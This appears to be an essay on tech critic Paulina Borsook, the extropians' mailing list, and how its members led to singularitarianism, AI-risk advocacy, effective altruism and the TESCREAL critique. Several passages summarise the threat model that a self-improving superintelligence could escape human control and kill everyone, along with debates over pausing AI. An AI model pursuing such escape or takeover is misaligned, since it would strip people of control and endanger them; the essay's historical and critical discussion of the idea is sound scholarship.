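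David Streitfeld's November 2025 New York Times profile, as extracted in The Nerd Reich's *Tech critic Paulina Borsook profiled in New York Times*, said that Borsook blamed the dot-com boom of the late 1990s for turning a sober and civic-minded community toxic. This simplifies her account. She did tell Bailey that business-school graduates had changed the industry for the worse, but she had first noticed technolibertarians in the early 1980s, and at Yale she said their culture had been in Silicon Valley "from the beginning". The difference matters for the extropians because they started their magazine in 1988, well before the boom.

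Durán calls the book "a work of prophecy" in his foreword, which he reprinted in The Nerd Reich's *‘The ghost was right’* (2026). He argues that every type of tech billionaire now in the news existed "in miniature" in the 1990s, and that Borsook saw what they would become. His chief example is Elon Musk, who put $291 million into Donald Trump's re-election campaign and then began dismantling parts of the government, although his companies had depended on federal contracts. The foreword doesn't mention the extropians or AI.

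Musk's contempt for a government that had paid him matches what Borsook described, but the rest of her account fits less well. The Garrison Center's *No Virtue in “Cyberselfish”-ness*, a libertarian reply to the revival, quotes her as writing that technolibertarians usually couldn't be bothered with conventional politics, but Musk spent $291 million on an election. In the 2001 paperback, Borsook also looked ahead to a time when high tech would be "just one industrial sector among many", which has not happened. Grossman had complained in her review that Borsook never quite settled on a prediction about how far libertarianism would spread in Washington.

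Reason added that libertarians oppose the things people now complain about in Big Tech, such as surveillance for the state and support for a president hostile to trade and immigration. Durán can reply that Borsook meant a mindset and not a doctrine, but if the mindset covers both abolishing the state and selling it surveillance software, it is too broad for anyone to predict much from it. Borsook offered a better explanation on Durán's podcast, which even Reason called thoughtful. She said executives may flatter Trump because they believe, like the economist Milton Friedman, that their first duty is to their shareholders.

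Borsook has claimed less for the book than Durán has. In 2000 she told Bailey, "I'm not building an argument in a policy-wonk sense", and said she came to no single conclusion. In 2026, according to Plutopia News Network's *Paulina Borsook on Tech, AI, and Billionaire Madness*, she described it as an imperfect snapshot of a long-standing mindset and found it strange to be celebrated for it after 25 years. She still avoids saying the title. She calls it "that damn book" and says it "ruined my life" in the Mother Jones profile, which Durán quotes in *Cyberselfish returns!*.

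## From the extropians to singularitarians and AI risk, 1996 to 2026

While Borsook was writing *Cyberselfish*, people on the extropians' mailing list were already arguing about what would happen once machines became smarter than humans. *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) names Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom as prominent members. Yudkowsky, an American teenager, wanted to build a smarter-than-human machine. Hanson, who helped More edit More's side of the debate with Borsook, had written in Extropy magazine about what uploaded minds would do to wages. When Tabarrok read the archive, he was repeatedly surprised by how much of the modern debate on AI and existential risk (the danger of human extinction or permanent collapse) the list had covered by 1996.

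The ideas may be older than that, because the archive is incomplete. In June 1999 a member, Harvey Newstrom, explained that the early list had been open only to paying members and that nobody had archived it. In *Re: Nextropians*, Yudkowsky (1999) was horrified and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. He was 19, and his e-mail signature included "Voting for Libertarians" and "Heading for Singularity".

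### "The Extropian Creed"

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, published "The Extropian Creed" in September 2000, the same month as Borsook's lecture at Yale. He liked several extropians and shared many of their hopes. But he thought the group was unique in combining technological optimism with libertarian politics, and he wanted people to oppose that alliance "with great vigor".

Goertzel traced the problem to the extropians' view of morality. They had noticed that moral codes differ between cultures and owe a lot to biology, and he understood the temptation to ignore human values altogether and pursue knowledge and power. But he found it hard to reconcile More, who imagined a superman overflowing with benevolence, with Moravec, who did not seem to care what became of people. Goertzel called this contradiction the movement's core weakness and a main source of its energy.

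The extropian Goertzel knew best was Sasha Chislenko, another of More's helpers in the debate with Borsook, who had died that summer. Chislenko had grown up in the Soviet Union and thought government was almost entirely evil. He once told Goertzel, only half joking, that air should be metered and that people who couldn't pay for it should suffocate. But he gave his own ideas away online and was always willing to help younger researchers. Goertzel concluded that his friend hadn't lived by the morality he preached. He thought extropianism had given Chislenko some relief from the confusions of ordinary life, but he warned readers against generalizing about the psychology of extropians from one man.

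Four or five years earlier, Goertzel had posted to the group's list that compassion was an ethical universal, and that cultures could not have developed unless people sometimes helped others without wanting anything in return. He hoped for a serious discussion, but got "a bit of flaming, some impassioned Ayn Rand-ish refutations", and then the members returned to their earlier topics. When his free 30 days as a new member ended, he decided not to pay. He was posting there in early August 1996, so the exchange probably happened around the time of the Borsook debate.

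This is only one man's memory of one thread, but it supports Borsook's complaint better than most of her own anecdotes about technologists, because Goertzel wanted the same technologies. Like Borsook, he compares the creed to a religion that spares its followers difficult ambiguities. He differs from her on regulation. He was "outraged and irritated" when governments stopped people from experimenting on their own minds and bodies, and he wanted a "humanist transhumanism".

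Goertzel singled out Yudkowsky as one of the more interesting young extropians. Like More, Yudkowsky had his own reasons for his libertarianism. He traced it partly to his childhood, when his parents' well-meant attempts to help him failed until they let him run his own life. He thought governments failed their citizens in the same way.

The essay ends with Goertzel's prediction that the extropians would keep contributing to the conversation without gaining the power to impose their views. He imagined cyborg despots selling air at fifty dollars a cubic metre and quoting old extropian writings to justify it, but he saw "very little risk" that the group's ideas would dominate the future. He was right about the Extropy Institute, which closed in 2006, but much less right about Yudkowsky.

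### From building AI to fearing it

In 2000 Yudkowsky planned to write a "seed AI", a fairly simple program that could change its own code. Each improvement would make the program better at finding the next one, until it was far more intelligent than its makers. It could then work out nanotechnology, life extension and the extropians' other goals for them. According to Goertzel, discussions on Yudkowsky's "Singularitarian" mailing list led to the Singularity Institute, founded that year to build such a program. Yudkowsky's co-founders included Brian Atkins, another member of the extropians' list.

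Yudkowsky at first assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what was right and do it, which implied that it was better to build one sooner. He gradually gave up this assumption. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) he already asked how to design a machine that would want to help people, and he later concluded that a superintelligence would kill everyone unless its makers solved that problem first. The Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

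Bostrom took a more academic route. In 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which they wanted to be open to transhumanists of all political views and more respectable than earlier groups. He published a paper on existential risks in 2002, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and brought the argument about AI to a wide audience with *Superintelligence* in 2014.

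Others from the same circle were not convinced. Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2008 and doubted that a single program would suddenly become far more capable than the rest of the world. Goertzel worked for a time as the Singularity Institute's director of research, but in 2010 he publicly rejected what he called its "Scary Idea". This was the claim that an advanced AI would almost certainly destroy humanity unless its makers had proved it safe.

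In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the institute Yudkowsky founded (Raskin, *Interview with Nate Soares*), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In it, they call on governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI everywhere. Soares and Connor Leahy also argue for a global halt in the podcast episode *The AI Doomers* (2025). The episode starts the story with the extropians of the 1980s and presents Yudkowsky as pivotal in turning optimism into fear.

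### How well Borsook's description fits them

Hostility to government is the trait that changed most. In an essay for Time in March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an international ban on large AI training runs. He wanted governments to track the chips and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A supporter of the ban could remain a libertarian about everything else, but could no longer hold that central control always does worse than the market. The ban would also depend on the inspections, treaties and enforcement that Borsook accused technologists of overlooking.

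Max More stayed much closer to his 1996 position and has written against pausing AI. He bases this view on the Proactionary Principle, which he wrote in 2004 in answer to the precautionary principle. It holds that people should be free to innovate, and that anyone who wants to restrict a technology should take into account the harm the restriction would do. A pause on AI might delay cures for ageing and disease, and people would die waiting for them. That loss is serious, but it outweighs the danger only if the chance of extinction is small or a pause would do little to reduce it. Yudkowsky also wants to end ageing, so he and More disagree mainly about what advanced AI would do.

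Borsook's complaint about indifference to other people is harder to apply to those who worry about AI, because many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time available. *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky* (Klein, 2021) introduces the movement through Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which looks for the charities that help people most per dollar. Karnofsky later gave much of his attention to AI. Kat Woods made a similar move. An episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking about which regulations might slow AI describes her as a "serial charity entrepreneur" who founded four effective altruist charities and now runs one for AI safety.

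These donors are generous, unlike the stingy technologists of Borsook's 1996 essay, but she might still object to how they give. In *Paulina Borsook Saw Tech Fascism Coming*, her podcast interview with Durán, she compared high-tech philanthropy to a cat that brings you a dead rat whether you want one or not. She meant that donors tried to solve every problem with technology because technology was all that interested them. That criticism is unfair to GiveWell, which recommends cheap, unglamorous things like mosquito nets. It makes more sense to ask whether it applies to donors who fund research on AI, since the researchers often share the donors' training and interests.

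Critics have also revived the charge in another form. Tushnet (2026), in *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?*, praises Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* for attacking reasoning that would justify letting people die now to improve the odds of trillions of people living in the far future. Like Borsook, she thinks our main problems are social and that pretending otherwise is profitable. The charge has some force against anyone who ranks causes mainly by the size of the future population. It has much less force against the call for a halt. Yudkowsky is trying to prevent humans from being left behind, which Moravec was prepared to accept, and a machine that killed everyone would kill the people alive today.

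Unease with the body has lasted better. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson all signed up for cryonics, and none of them thinks people should accept ageing. This shows the discomfort with being human that Borsook described only if mortality is essential to being human. Someone who has watched a parent die may hate death without disliking bodies or other people. Attitudes to depending on other people did change. People could follow More's old advice to upgrade themselves individually, but a worldwide halt to AI development works only if everyone can rely on everyone else to keep to it.

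Their trust in technology has partly survived. Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, finds that transhumanists tend to treat life as an engineering problem and to underestimate how hard technology is to control. Yudkowsky now thinks nobody knows how to control the most important technology, but he still treats the danger as an unsolved technical problem and expects wonderful things if somebody eventually solves it.

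Keep and Douglas make a related complaint in *The Origin of Tech Species*. Keep says that AI-risk researchers think only they can stop a machine from killing everyone, and that they expect a machine to be helpful if it only ever makes rational decisions. The charge of arrogance fits the early Singularity Institute, which meant to build the machine itself. The claim about rationality is wrong about Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who both argue that a perfectly rational machine could pursue almost any goal, including one that is fatal to us. Yudkowsky began to worry about AI when he stopped believing that rationality would make a machine helpful.

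### Shared members, shared ideas and influence

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson all posted to the extropian mailing list, and at least two of the Singularity Institute's founders came from it. But being on the list is weak evidence of what they took from its other members. Hanson, for example, came to a different view of AI.

Shared ideas are also easy to find, but many of them did not start with the extropians. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that surpassed people at everything, including designing machines, would design better ones. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within 30 years and soon end the human era. Soares told Raskin that Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* was probably one of his favourite books, and that Vinge had attended a meeting on AI alignment in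 2015. A person could therefore meet these ideas in fiction without reading the extropians' list.

Influence is the hardest of the three to show. Keep argues that the extropians had an undue influence on 25 years of technology culture, and follows Bostrom from the list to his academic institutes. In the same conversation, Douglas doesn't want to give the connections too much weight. He compares tracing them to *Foucault's Pendulum*, Umberto Eco's novel about a man who half invents a conspiracy by looking for one. Grba (2025) claims more broadly that speculation about AI "drives AI industry practices", but companies also build AI because customers pay for it.

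The best evidence of influence concerns Yudkowsky himself. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic, but he was in a position to know about OpenAI. If he was right, Yudkowsky helped set off the AI race, which he now wants governments to stop. But Yudkowsky was a former extropian who had dropped much of the creed, so his influence does not show that extropian politics shaped those companies.

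Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, makes the boldest causal claim. She calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" and argues that its leaders and funders set out to make transhumanism look like the natural extension of foreign aid. If she is right, the movement's charity is weak evidence against Borsook, because it was partly a way of recruiting for transhumanism. But shared members and vocabulary cannot establish what people intended. The overlap would look much the same if donors had started with malaria and later come to fear AI.

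### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, put these movements into a single family in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper of 2024. Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025) spells out the acronym:

- transhumanism
- extropianism
- singularitarianism
- cosmism, which hopes to spread intelligence through the universe
- rationalism, here the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking
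- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that the very long-run future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics, because all of them hope to produce a superior kind of being. They also argue that the movements help explain why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence. They think the promise of utopia and the fear of extinction both distract from the harm that AI already does to workers and minorities. Their engineering argument doesn't depend on the history. They say nobody can show that a system meant to do everything is safe, because engineers test a product against its intended use and such a system has no specific one.

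The writer R. U. Sirius, who had earlier disputed Borsook's accuracy on the WELL, interviewed Torres about the acronym in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* Sirius mainly wanted to know how many people really accept the whole set. This is a good question, because a list of seven overlapping movements can be accurate even if hardly anybody belongs to all of them. Hughes and Eli Sennesh wrote in 2023 that an earlier version of the argument resembled a conspiracy theory and left out the left-wing futurists. Thomas, a critic of transhumanism, also divides it into techno-libertarian and techno-progressive wings, with Hughes as the best-known member of the latter.

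The bundle also groups people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible with people who want to ban it. Torres answers that both sides hope for much the same posthuman future and disagree about how dangerous it is to get there. That is a fair description of Yudkowsky and More, but it doesn't much help a government decide whether to allow the next training run, because the government has to know who is right about the danger.

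Explaining people by their creed has limits. In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, one participant tells Metz, a journalist working on a book about the builders of AI, that comparing belief in the Singularity to religion is not "an adequate explanation of what's going on in these people's heads". The same objection applies to Borsook and Goertzel, who both made the comparison. People can hold a belief with religious fervor and also have reasons for it, so critics still have to examine those reasons.

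It is unclear whether Gebru and Torres drew on Borsook. Their argument doesn't depend on her work, because she started from the public money behind Silicon Valley and they started from eugenics.

### Borsook on AI

Since her book regained attention, Borsook has talked about AI mostly in terms of hype, waste and bad taste. The 2026 conversation summarised by Plutopia News Network covered "AI slop" and the environmental and social harms of generative AI. In it, she praised the satirical video "Greenland Defense Front" as a rare case of artists using AI creatively and keeping control of it. In the 2025 New York Times profile excerpted by The Nerd Reich, she also complained about people dismissing AI's effects on the environment.

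On his podcast, Durán described people in tech who dream of a transhuman world "where everything is eaten by AI", and asked Borsook where their lack of humanity came from. She replied that some of them might be bad at imagining what others feel, and that first-person shooter games had taught them to see other people as wallpaper or targets. She later brought up Philip Slater's *Wealth Addiction*, a book from the early 1980s about rich people who cannot stop grasping for more. She did not discuss whether AI could do what the people Durán described expected, or whether it might escape human control.

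She does not appear to have taken a position on AI risk anywhere else, and her remarks on the podcast suggest why the subject might not attract her. She said that when she started work in the industry, she thought of computers as infrastructure, like water or electricity, and "not worth fetishizing". Someone who sees AI that way will worry about who pays for the power and who gets the profits. She could be right about both and still be wrong about the danger, because Yudkowsky's argument is about what a superintelligent machine would do, not about the people who first worried about it.
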